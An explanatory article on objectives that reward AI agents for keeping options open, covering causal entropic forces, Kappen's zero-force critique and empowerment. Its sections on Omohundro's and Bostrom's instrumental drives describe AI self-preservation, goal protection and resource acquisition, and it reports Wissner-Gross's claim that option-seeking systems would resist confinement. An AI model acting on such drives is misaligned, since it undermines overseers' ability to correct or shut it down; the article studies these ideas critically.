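# Making intelligence itself an AI agent's objective, and the risks of open-ended resource maximisation

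## What it means to make intelligence the objective

An option-maximising objective rewards an artificial agent for the number or variety of futures open to it, rather than for finishing a particular task. Researchers in physics, robotics and machine learning have proposed several such objectives since the mid-2000s, reasoning that an agent that keeps its options open will act intelligently in any situation. A few philosophers go further and hold that an advanced agent would, or should, want intelligence for its own sake.

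Four terms recur throughout this work. An *agent* is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and acts on them. Its *objective* is the quantity that its designers build or train it to maximise. A *state* is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what can happen next. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has seen so far. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the set-up with a coin game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise, and then the game starts again. The player is the agent and the money is the objective. The state includes the coins in play and any bias they have. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with fair coins it wins half the time, compared with a quarter of the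 time for "always guess two". A better policy is to keep a tally of the results and change the guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

### Why drop the task

The objective is easy to specify in the coin game, but a designer has to work one out for a household robot or a simulated animal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, objected to how much work this takes. A utility function, the formula that defines which situations an agent prefers, usually fits only one system and one task. For each new task, the designer has to translate the job into the formula's terms again and then adjust the result.

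Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training an agent by rewarding it, works very well when the rewards are dense, as Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. But organisms in nature cope without being given a reward function. Belikov infers that evolution must have equipped them with some kind of intrinsic preference. The hope is to find an artificial counterpart, a reward that the agent can compute from its own observations in any environment.

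Homeostasis is one natural source of objectives. An animal keeps its temperature or blood sugar near a set level by acting to correct any deviation. Klyubin and colleagues point out that this mechanism is universal, but the variables it regulates evolved separately in different groups of organisms. They wanted a quantity that could guide behaviour without a list of variables for each group. Their clue was that having more options is an advantage in very different settings. An Othello player with more legal moves is better placed, other things being equal. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. Seeking status, money or control can therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what to do next. They summarise this as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

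Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use a corkscrew as an example in *Empowerment*. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing their lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues call a measure of this kind of value *task-independent*. It depends on how the agent's body and senses connect the agent to the world, not on any particular goal or outside reward.

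The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross stated the idea most boldly. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes him as saying that Entropica, software that balanced a pole on a moving cart without being told to, "does not require the explicit specification of a goal", unlike essentially any other AI. Entropica had no task, but it did have an objective, because its makers had programmed it to keep the variety of reachable futures as large as possible. The same is true of every proposal of this family, and much confusion comes from mistaking "no task" for "no objective".

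### Three claims that often travel together

"Intelligence is about keeping options open" can mean at least three things.

It can be a *description* of intelligent behaviour as option-seeking, wherever that behaviour occurs. Wissner-Gross asserts this outright in his talk *A new equation for intelligence* (2013), where he calls intelligence "a physical process that tries to maximize future freedom of action". In the more guarded research paper behind the talk, *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) write that their simulations suggest a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour. Salge and colleagues propose a similarly descriptive hypothesis about empowerment, a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. They suggest that evolution produced organisms which "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximising their empowerment".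 An animal need not calculate its empowerment to fit this hypothesis, as long as its habits produce the same behaviour as the calculation would. One could test this by computing which situations give an animal most influence and then watching whether it heads for them.

It can also be *engineering advice* to train agents on this quantity because they will then do useful things. Salge and colleagues list this as a separate hypothesis, that empowerment can give artificial agents a task-independent motivation. The test is whether machines built this way perform well, and with what drawbacks, rather than how animals behave. In 2013, they said that work on empowerment had not yet produced a conclusive argument for any of their hypotheses.

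Or it can be a claim about value, that agents ought to want more intelligence, or more open futures, as an end in itself. The philosopher Nick Land defends a version of this claim. Experiments such as balancing a pole on a cart can't settle it, because it concerns what is worth wanting.

Othello illustrates the difference between the three claims. Suppose a study found that strong players nearly always choose moves that keep many replies available. That would describe strong players, but a program trained only to maximise its available moves might still play badly. Even if the program played well, neither result would show that having moves available matters more than winning. A single sentence can make more than one of these claims. Wissner-Gross ends his talk by offering his maxim to future generations both to help them build artificial intelligence and to help them understand human intelligence,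 which combines the description with the engineering advice.

### Intelligence presupposes goals

A designer who wants to tell a machine simply to be intelligent would naturally start with a definition of intelligence. The best-known one in AI research comes from Legg and Hutter, who collected definitions by psychologists and extracted what they had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes it as among the closest definitions to a consensus among researchers.

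Making intelligence the whole objective is puzzling under this definition, which describes an ability to achieve goals. An agent told only to "be intelligent" still hasn't been told what to be intelligent at. Legg and Hutter considered goals indispensable to their account. They allow that an agent with nothing to apply its intelligence to might still be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence and it would make no practical difference. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) had already made much the same point, saying that without any objective, an agent's intelligence would have "no observable consequences".

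They had to decide how to give the agent its goal. Building it in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require language, which even dogs and cats lack. So they added a separate channel that carries a single number, the reward, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is. Every such agent has the same fixed goal in the narrow sense of collecting reward, but the goal is flexible in a broader sense because the environment determines what earns reward, such as guessing coin tosses or solving a puzzle.

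There are two obvious ways around the puzzle. One is to grade the agent across an enormous collection of environments, each with its own rewards, so that no single goal dominates. Legg and Hutter's formal intelligence score does this. The other is to make the agent maximise something that helps with nearly any goal. Option-maximising objectives take this second approach, which depends on an older distinction between ends and means.

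### Final goals, instrumental goals and drives

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps achieve another goal. For most people, a train ticket is purely instrumental, while seeing a friend at the end of the journey is closer to a final goal. An agent's objective is what its designers train it to maximise, which may differ from the final goals it ends up with.

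Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that very different final goals would produce much the same instrumental goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, describes "drives" that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess.

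Omohundro argues that a chess-playing robot has a strong reason to improve itself, because more efficient algorithms would make it play better from then on. But a careless change might alter its goals, which by its present standards would ruin its whole future. It therefore has reason to study its own workings, clarify its goals and remove inconsistencies among them. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would keep driving between the cities, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Removing such inconsistencies pushes an agent towards a consistent utility function, which it will then protect from alteration, with a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might add a taste for retribution to its utility function if letting others see the change would deter them from attacking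 it. The robot also has reason to protect itself, because it cannot play chess if it is switched off. Finally, it has reason to acquire resources (space, time, matter and usable energy), because more of them help with almost any goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this line of thought into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could thus have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, or of calculating digits of pi. But a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only that these combinations of intelligence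 and goals are possible, not that they are all equally easy to build or equally likely. Philosophers dispute the thesis, and the claim that intelligence is the one goal an advanced agent would keep directly challenges it.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom names five: surviving, keeping one's current final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later researchers proved theorems about when an agent's best policies tend to seek power. The thesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because it concerns instrumental goals, while orthogonality concerns the final goals agents might have.

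Bostrom accepts Omohundro's underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observes that filing a tax return is a convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also argues that the convergence has limits. Gaining intelligence takes time and effort, and an agent with good advisers, or with little left to decide, may do better with less of it. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

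An option-maximising objective is odd because keeping options open is ordinarily a means. Survival and money, for example, are worth having for what they make possible later. These proposals make keeping options open the end, and ordinary goals become the means. Wissner-Gross says in his talk that goal-seeking follows from option-seeking, since an agent will pass through a narrow tunnel to reach the many places on the other side, as an investor ties up cash now to have more later. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, finds the same inversion in the maximum occupancy principle, the proposal that agents act so as to visit as many future actions and states as possible. On that view, an animal eats so that it can keep moving through the world in varied ways, and death is bad because it ends that variety.

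### Entropy and mutual information

To maximise options, a machine must quantify them. The formal proposals use two measures from information theory rather than a simple count, because some possibilities are far likelier than others.

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how many outcomes are possible and how evenly probability is spread over them. For a quantity X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

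H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its result is rarely surprising. Belikov gives two more examples: ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 3.32 bits, and if an agent on a grid moves up, down, left or right with equal probability, its next square has an entropy of 2 bits. In the two-coin game, the number of heads is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

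*Mutual information* measures how many bits knowing one quantity tells you about another. It is the entropy of the one minus the entropy that remains once you know the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose the player looks at one of the two coins and sees heads. The total must be one or two, with equal chances, so the uncertainty falls from 1.5 bits to 1. Seeing tails would also leave 1 bit. The mutual information between that coin and the total is therefore half a bit. The mutual information between the player's guess and how the coins land is zero, because guessing has no effect on the coins. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't be used on its own to tell which quantity influences the other.

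For an agent, the relevant mutual information is between its actions and what happens next. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead, as far as it can perceive, to the same result. It has no control, so the mutual information is 0 bits. If an agent can reliably bring about either of two states, can tell them apart, and chooses each half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit.

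Maximising entropy is different from maximising mutual information. If an agent turns a working lamp on or off with equal probability, the lamp's next state has an entropy of 1 bit, and the agent's action determines that state completely. If the wire to the switch is then cut and the lamp flickers at random, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information between switch and lamp falls to zero. An objective that counted only the variety of the lamp's possible states would score both cases equally, while one that counted only the agent's influence over the lamp would score the second case zero.

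## Causal entropic forces and the variety of possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer built their objective from entropy alone, without mutual information. They modified the entropic force, a familiar effect in physics, so that it depends on possible futures and moves an object towards the position that leaves the greatest variety of them. In small computer simulations, this rule balanced a pole and solved simplified versions of two animal intelligence tests. But in *Comment*, the neurophysicist Hilbert Kappen (2018) calculated that the published formula gives no force under the conditions of those simulations, so it is unclear why they worked.

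### From present states to future paths

In physics, entropy depends on how many detailed arrangements, or *microstates*, fit the same overall description, or *macrostate*. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) gives the example of gas in a box, whose molecules have far more ways to spread evenly through the box than to gather in one corner. The spread-out gas therefore has higher entropy, and random motion practically never gathers the molecules in a corner.

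An *entropic force* is a push or pull that comes from this difference in numbers. A long, flexible molecule can crumple in a vast number of ways but can lie straight in only one. Heat keeps jostling it, so it tends to crumple, and anyone holding its two ends would feel a pull. The formula is

F(X₀) = T ∇S(X), at X = X₀.

X₀ is the present macrostate, T is the temperature of the surroundings and S(X) is the entropy of macrostate X. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The force therefore points towards macrostates with more arrangements and grows with temperature.

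Wissner-Gross and Freer wanted a force with foresight, in contrast to "greedily maximizing instantaneous entropy production". So they counted paths instead of arrangements. A path is a complete history of the system's positions and momenta from the present until a time τ (the Greek letter tau) later. All the paths that start from the same present state form one macrostate, and its entropy is the *causal path entropy*:

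S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

This is the formula for the entropy of a coin toss, with paths in place of outcomes. The present state is x(0), and x(t) is one path leading from it. Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system follows that path, allowing for everything its surroundings might do. The formula uses an integral to add up the contributions of all the paths because a continuous system has too many to list. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, and the natural logarithm, ln, give the answer in physicists' units instead of bits.

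For example, suppose that a walker in a corridor of five squares steps left or right at random, except that from an end square it can only step inward. From the middle square, there are four equally likely two-step paths, so the path entropy is 2 bits. From an end square, there are only two equally likely paths, so it is 1 bit. From a square in between, one path has a probability of a half and two have a probability of a quarter, so it is 1.5 bits. Path entropy therefore rises by half a bit with each square towards the middle.

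The *causal entropic force* follows that rise:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), at X = X₀.

The causal entropic force has two free parameters. T_c, the *causal path temperature*, sets how strongly it pushes towards states with more varied futures. τ, the *horizon*, sets how far ahead the paths run. In the corridor, the force pushes the walker towards the middle. With a horizon of only one step, it would not favour the middle, because the three inner squares would tie at 1 bit.

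Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force vanishes as the horizon shrinks to zero. It also vanishes if the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, since only one future is then possible, or if the laws of motion are the same at every position, since no place then offers better prospects than another. Because of this last case, they confined their simulated objects to a bounded region.

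To calculate the force, they gave the objects small random kicks at regular intervals, as heat would. For a part j of the system, the force becomes

F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

Here f_j(0) is the first random kick on a path and T_r is the temperature of the heat source. The integral is a kind of average of these first kicks, with more weight on kicks that lead to a greater diversity of later paths. That diversity covers every moving part of the system, including parts the force does not act on directly. The force on a cart can therefore depend on how an attached pole might move.

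Some of this mathematics was older. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Enrique Canessa (2013) compared the main equations with his own from 2004, which describe an elastic body made of moving particles. They have much the same form, and his force also equals a temperature multiplied by the rate at which entropy changes with position. But Canessa's probabilities concern the state a system is in, whereas causal path entropy concerns the paths it could take. His claim to have been first is therefore fair for the form of the equations but weaker for the idea of looking ahead.

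A broader claim of priority appears in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter who had worked with Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, wrote that Polani had long studied "an essentially identical concept". The two ideas are close, but path entropy, unlike empowerment, also counts random variety that the agent can't influence.

### Four simulations

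The simplest simulation had one particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed it to the centre, the point farthest from the walls, where random motion can take the greatest variety of paths. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position would also drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

Wissner-Gross and Freer then simulated a cart with a pole attached. The force acted only on the cart, and the pole started out hanging straight down. The cart swung the pole up and kept it there, with small movements that resembled the swaying of a person standing still. Their explanation is that an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which limits the variety of its angular momentum. Earlier research had found that random noise can help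 keep a pole upright, and the advance here was to swing it up from below.

The other two simulations copied tests that researchers had given to animals such as chimpanzees, crows and elephants. In the tool puzzle, a large disc represented the animal, and the force acted on that disc alone. One small disc lay in the open, and another sat inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The large disc struck the loose disc, which went into the tube and knocked the other one out. The large disc could then push the freed disc around, so the whole system had more possible futures.

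The cooperation puzzle had two discs in separate compartments, each under its own causal entropic force. A string with a light handle at each end ran between the compartments and passed around a movable bar that carried a third disc. Pulling both ends together moved the third disc much more strongly than pulling one end, or both at different times. The two discs started from unequal positions, so one could lose the string if they didn't synchronise their pushes. They lined up, pushed down on both handles together and brought the third disc within reach.

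In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter objected to calling the first of these results tool use. In the commenter's view, someone runs the simulation, sees where the discs end up, and only then labels them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food, to make the outcome look like something an intelligent creature would want. The objection is partly unfair, because Wissner-Gross and Freer took the layout from animal tests and had roles for the discs in mind beforehand. But the labels play no part in the calculation. A hungry crow pokes a stick into a tube to get food, and would presumably lose interest if the tube held a pebble. The calculation favours freeing a pebble as much as freeing food, since either one adds to the variety of possible futures once it can move. The commenter added that much of the intelligence lies in choosing the right quantity to maximise, and in these simulations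 people had made that choice.

Wissner-Gross and Freer found non-trivial behaviour in all four systems under two conditions. The energy of the force, k_B T_c, was larger than the typical energy of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon, τ, was longer than the system's typical time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle under gravity. Choosing T_c and τ therefore requires knowing roughly how heavy and how slow the system is, even though nobody has to specify a task.

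Wissner-Gross and Freer knew of no simple physical process that had completed such animal cognition tests before. They proposed that real organisms might estimate the causal entropic force by imagining many random futures, using a learned model of the world. Organisms that did this would cope better with change, so natural selection might favour them.

### Kappen's derivation of a zero force

Kappen considers systems in which the next step depends only on the present state and a random kick. The entropy of a whole path is then the sum of the entropy that each step adds:

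S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + Σ ∫ q(x_t|x₀) s_t(x_t) dx_t, summed over t = 1 to T − 1.

Here x₀ is the starting state and T is the number of steps up to the horizon. The probability that the system will be in state x_t after t steps is q(x_t|x₀), and s_t(x_t) measures how uncertain the next step is from there. The total is the uncertainty of the next step in each state, weighted by the probability that the system is in that state and added up over all the steps.

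The kicks in the simulations follow a bell curve. For a single moving part, the entropy of a step is

s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½,

where ν is the variance of the kick, a measure of how widely it is spread. The centre of the curve does not appear in this formula. Gravity, for example, affects where the next step will probably lead, but it has no effect on how uncertain the step is. If the kicks have the same variance everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system happens to be. The total is then the same from every starting state. A quantity that is the same everywhere has no gradient, so the causal entropic force is zero.

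Wissner-Gross and Freer make the same assumptions in the original paper, dividing time into short steps, making each step depend only on the one before, and using kicks of the same typical size at every position. Their formula for the force gives the same answer. When the kicks follow a bell curve, the probability of a path depends on the size of its kicks, not their direction, so first kicks to the left and to the right cancel out in the average.

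In the corridor, path entropy varied only because the walker's moves from the end squares were not random. Suppose instead that a walker who tries to step through an end wall stays put. Every step then has two equally likely results, so each of the five squares has four equally likely two-step paths, which gives 2 bits, and the middle square no longer has an advantage.

Kappen considers several ways the force might still exist. One is that the walls absorb whatever hits them, which would cut some paths short and make path entropy depend on the starting point. The behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. But the collisions in the simulations are elastic, so objects bounce off without losing energy. Such a collision replaces a path with its mirror image and leaves the entropy unchanged.

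The derivation also fails if the calculation includes only some of the system's variables, because the next step then also depends on the variables left out. Kappen concedes that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. But this explanation fits poorly with the original paper, in which Wissner-Gross and Freer measure the diversity of paths over all the variables.

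Making the time steps infinitely short doesn't help either, since path entropy then has no finite value. One can replace it with *relative entropy*, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system. Relative entropy does depend on the starting state and could produce a force. But its value also depends on the reference system, and Kappen points out that the original paper does not specify one.

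In systems where the noise does vary from place to place, path entropy is higher where the noise is stronger. The force in his formula would therefore tend to push an agent towards noisy surroundings, whether or not the agent could control anything there.

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. Their program may have maximised something slightly different from the published formula. A GitHub project that tries to reimplement their particle in a box from the paper and its supplement simulates many random walks and estimates how likely each end point is. Kappen's proof doesn't cover this measure, which is based on where walks end rather than on the entropy of whole paths. The project's code "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably" and sends the particle the wrong way, which the programmer puts down to a coding error, so the project has not settled whether the experiment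 works.

Another solution is to treat all permitted paths as equally likely, whatever their real probabilities. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, which applies the principle to group decisions, presents this as an assumption of maximum ignorance about the future. The chance of moving to a neighbouring state is then proportional to the number of paths that lead on from it. In the original corridor, a walker beside an end square would be twice as likely to step to the middle as to the end, because four two-step paths start from the middle and only two from the end. This reproduces the particle's pull towards the centre. However, the method works only if the walls reduce the number of available moves, and it replaces the system's actual behaviour with a rule for counting possibilities.

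### Invented physics and the claims for Entropica

Even if the formula produces a force, there is no physical reason for it to act on real particles. An ordinary entropic force results from random jostling, but a causal entropic force depends on what could happen later, and Ball observed that the researchers had simply imposed it on the particles. Two critics of current AI, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, attacked the work in *The New Yorker* partly for this reason. As Ball recounts in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), they called the physics made up, and Davis thought the paper hardly belonged in a physics journal.

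Ball disagreed. Physicists, especially in cosmology and string theory, often ask what would happen if a system followed a different rule, and they learn from the answer which features of a phenomenon are essential. He also thought this rule was well motivated, because other physicists had already proposed that some systems maximise the rate at which they produce entropy, though only from moment to moment.

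Davis attributed the disagreement to a difference between fields. He told Ball that a physicist may admire a single compact equation that roughly imitates intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want a theory that explains or computes as much as the best existing ones and care very little whether it is compact. Four simulations with a few moving parts could meet the physicist's standard but not that of psychologists and AI researchers.

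Ball conceded more about the publicity. He thought the paper was sober, but he found a promotional video for Entropica, the name of both the software and Wissner-Gross's start-up, "rather over the top". The video showed the moving discs alongside real animals using tools and cooperating, and included a claim that the software could make money by trading stocks without being told to. Ball asked whether it had really made money or had only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation. He saw little evidence for the larger claims and no indication of how the software worked.

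Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that his group viewed the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence", and that his company was exploring uses in robotics, economics and defence. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies biological and social systems, called the paper provocative and "not science as usual". Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, wanted to understand how the software achieved its results and had some reservations, though he thought they might come from differences in jargon. Ball expected Entropica's success to depend on whether it could solve real problems. It is unclear what happened to the company afterwards.

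### Control first, intelligence afterwards

Wissner-Gross's boldest claim was that intelligence might emerge from the effort to control the future, or more exactly to keep as many possible futures open as one can. In the conventional story, people first build a very intelligent machine, which then decides to take over the world. "We may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong," he said in io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. He cited an agent on a pogo stick that "broke" its own simulation as an early sign, and he expected such systems to resist confinement. Edge's *Intelligence As a Property* contains a similar proposal, in which upright walking, tool use and cooperation are side effects of a process that maximises future freedom of action.

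This also reverses Omohundro's argument about drives. Omohundro's chess-playing robot already has a goal and the ability to plan, and it seeks resources because they will help it win. Wissner-Gross starts with a system that tries to keep many futures open and expects planning and goals to follow.

The simulations support only a small part of this. The programmers built in the pursuit of open futures from the start, so it was bound to come before any clever-looking behaviour. Setting aside Kappen's doubts about the formula, the results show that option-seeking can be enough to produce a few such behaviours in simple settings, but not whether intelligence in animals or computers arose that way.

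The reversal also has to explain how an agent could seek control before it had any intelligence. To keep its options open, an agent has to work out which actions lead to which futures. Inside Science notes that the proposal requires a system to process information and predict possible futures very quickly. Prediction is a large part of what Bostrom and others mean by intelligence, so the agent needs at least some intelligence from the beginning. A weaker claim avoids this problem. Once an organism can predict a little, a tendency to keep its options open might make better prediction more valuable, and the tendency and the ability to predict could then develop together.

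Wissner-Gross's example of the board game Go also poses a problem for his argument. He told io9 that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins, but that fraction measures progress towards a goal the programmers specified. A program designed only to keep its options open would rate a continuation that led to defeat as highly as one that led to victory.

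### Path entropy after 2013

Later researchers have mostly used causal path entropy to model groups. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, start from the same two formulas but use a more practical measure in their simulations. Each agent simulates a fixed number of random walks from its present position and measures how spread out each one is by its *radius of gyration*, which is based on how far the path's points lie from its centre. Walks tend to be compact near a wall or another agent and can be longer and looser in open space.

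This measure can vary with position even where path entropy does not. In the corridor with bouncing walls, two-step walks from the middle together reach all five squares, while those from an end reach only three. An agent that preferred spread-out walks would still have a reason to leave the end.

Hornischer and colleagues placed 800 such agents on a flat surface and varied how far ahead they looked, measured by the average distance between the start and end of an imagined walk. When this distance was 0.8 times an agent's width, the agents were scattered at random. They formed short chains at 3.2 widths and a labyrinth at 5.6, and by about 10 the chains had joined into roughly hexagonal cells. The agents had no rule for lining up. They sought only room to move, and forming a chain leaves more open space on either side of it.

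Chains can also form without foresight, however. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated agents that wander at random on a grid, moving only into empty neighbouring squares, and stay still while they touch at least two others. These agents also gathered into long chains. A connected cluster stretched from one side of the grid to the other once agents filled about 46% of the squares, compared with about 59% when agents were placed at random and did not move. The two models have different rules, so this doesn't show that foresight is irrelevant in the earlier one, but the finished chains alone don't show that agents looked ahead.

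In robotics, *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (Shah and Tiomkin, 2026) proposes another objective that doesn't specify a task. It cites the 2013 paper among the work linking intelligence to a balance between instability and control. The objective measures how quickly tiny disturbances would grow if the agent stopped correcting them. It is calculated as the sum of the positive *Lyapunov exponents*, which are the rates at which small disturbances grow in different directions. An upright pole scores higher than one hanging at rest because even a slight tilt soon makes an upright pole fall. An agent with this objective seeks unstable positions that it can still control.

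With no other reward, a simulated humanoid learned to get up from the ground and stay standing. Shah and Tiomkin report that earlier task-free methods failed at this, and that theirs also did better on standard robot-learning tests. Kappen's objection doesn't apply to their measure, because how much a disturbance grows depends on the body's mechanics and so varies with posture, even if the random kicks are the same size everywhere. Their mathematical link between instability and control assumes a controller that corrects each disturbance in the best possible way, and they caution that the link may not hold for a neural network.

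## Empowerment, or control over the future

Empowerment covers only the futures that an agent can bring about by its own actions and then tell apart with its own sensors, whereas causal path entropy covers everything that could happen to the agent, including what chance decides. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a single quantity that could guide any agent with a body and senses. Researchers have since used it to steer robots and simulated creatures that have no task, and to measure how capable an agent is.

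### Actions as a message

The definition comes from communication theory. Suppose a caller speaks into a noisy telephone line and a listener hears a garbled version. The mutual information between what the caller says and what the listener hears depends on both the line and the caller, because someone who always says the same word conveys nothing even over a perfect line. The *channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing words can achieve, so it depends only on the line.

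Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a line of this kind, running from an agent's actions to its own sensors. If the agent takes n actions in a row, written Aⁿ, and S is what it senses after the last of them, its *n-step empowerment* is

E = max I(Aⁿ; S), over all probability distributions p(aⁿ).

The number n is the horizon. The distribution p(aⁿ) gives the probability of each sequence of actions, and the maximum is the highest score any distribution achieves. The agent doesn't have to choose its actions according to that distribution. For example, a driver waiting at a crossroads has the same empowerment whether or not they turn.

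Unlike mutual information, empowerment separates cause from effect, because calculating it means setting the actions freely and then seeing what changes. A barometer's needle carries information about tomorrow's weather, but pushing the needle round by hand doesn't change the weather, so it gives a person zero empowerment over it.

Empowerment is also zero if the agent can't sense what it has done. A person at a lamp's switch has zero empowerment over the lamp if the wire is cut, or if the switch works but they are blindfolded. Unreliable control gives values in between. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch's setting one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after each press, and empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

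Many later researchers measure an agent's influence over the state of the world itself instead of over its sensor readings. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows that, when nothing is random, the two measures agree only if the agent can tell apart the outcomes it would use to send information. For an agent with poor senses, the state-based measure is higher.

### Two steps on a grid

In a simple example, an agent on a large open grid senses its own position. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Nothing is random, so each sequence of moves leads to exactly one cell. The agent sends the most information by choosing one sequence for each reachable cell and making these sequences equally likely. Its empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

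In two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells: the starting cell, its four neighbours and the eight cells two steps away. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. For n steps, Klyubin and colleagues give the formula log₂(2n² + 2n + 1). If walls stop the agent's movement, it can reach only nine cells from the middle of a long wall (3.17 bits) and six from a corner (2.58 bits).

The maximum in the definition matters even here. Of the agent's 25 possible two-step sequences, five end at the starting cell, but only one reaches the cell two steps north. An agent that chose among all 25 at random would end near the start too often to achieve the maximum, and its actions would carry only 3.54 bits.

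Now suppose that, whatever the agent does, a wind drops it on one of the 13 cells at random. Its position still has an entropy of 3.70 bits, but its empowerment is zero.

The agent also needs to know where it is. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent that can move in four directions on an infinite grid. If the agent knows its position, its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict what its sensors will read after any move, and its empowerment is zero. Researchers call empowerment *context-dependent* when it is calculated for a known situation and *context-free* when the situation is unknown. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* points out that only the context-dependent kind can guide decisions, because the agent has to compare situations.

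The standard definition also requires the agent to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose someone rewires a lamp's switch at random just before the agent presses it, and a sign shows how it is wired. An agent that had already committed to a press would have no control over the lamp, but one that could read the sign first would have complete control, or 1 bit of empowerment. Allowing such reactions never lowers the result, because fixed plans are among the strategies that a reacting agent can choose (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, 2026). Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings, and most work uses fixed plans because they are much easier to calculate.

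### Boxes, mazes and a pole

Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure on a grid with a single box, using a horizon of five steps. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocked some of the agent's paths and slightly lowered empowerment in nearby cells. When the agent could both push and see the box, it could produce different combinations of its own position and the box's, and empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable outcomes. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box.

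The researchers used the same formula each time and never told the agent that boxes were interesting. An agent seeking empowerment would approach the box if it could both push and see it, and otherwise would avoid or ignore it. But the researchers chose what the agent could sense, and that choice alone determined whether the pushable box mattered.

They also calculated empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so an agent that looks only a few steps ahead can find central places without a map. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how widely this relationship holds. It must fail if the world changes character just beyond the agent's horizon. For example, an agent too far from the pushable box gets no hint of it.

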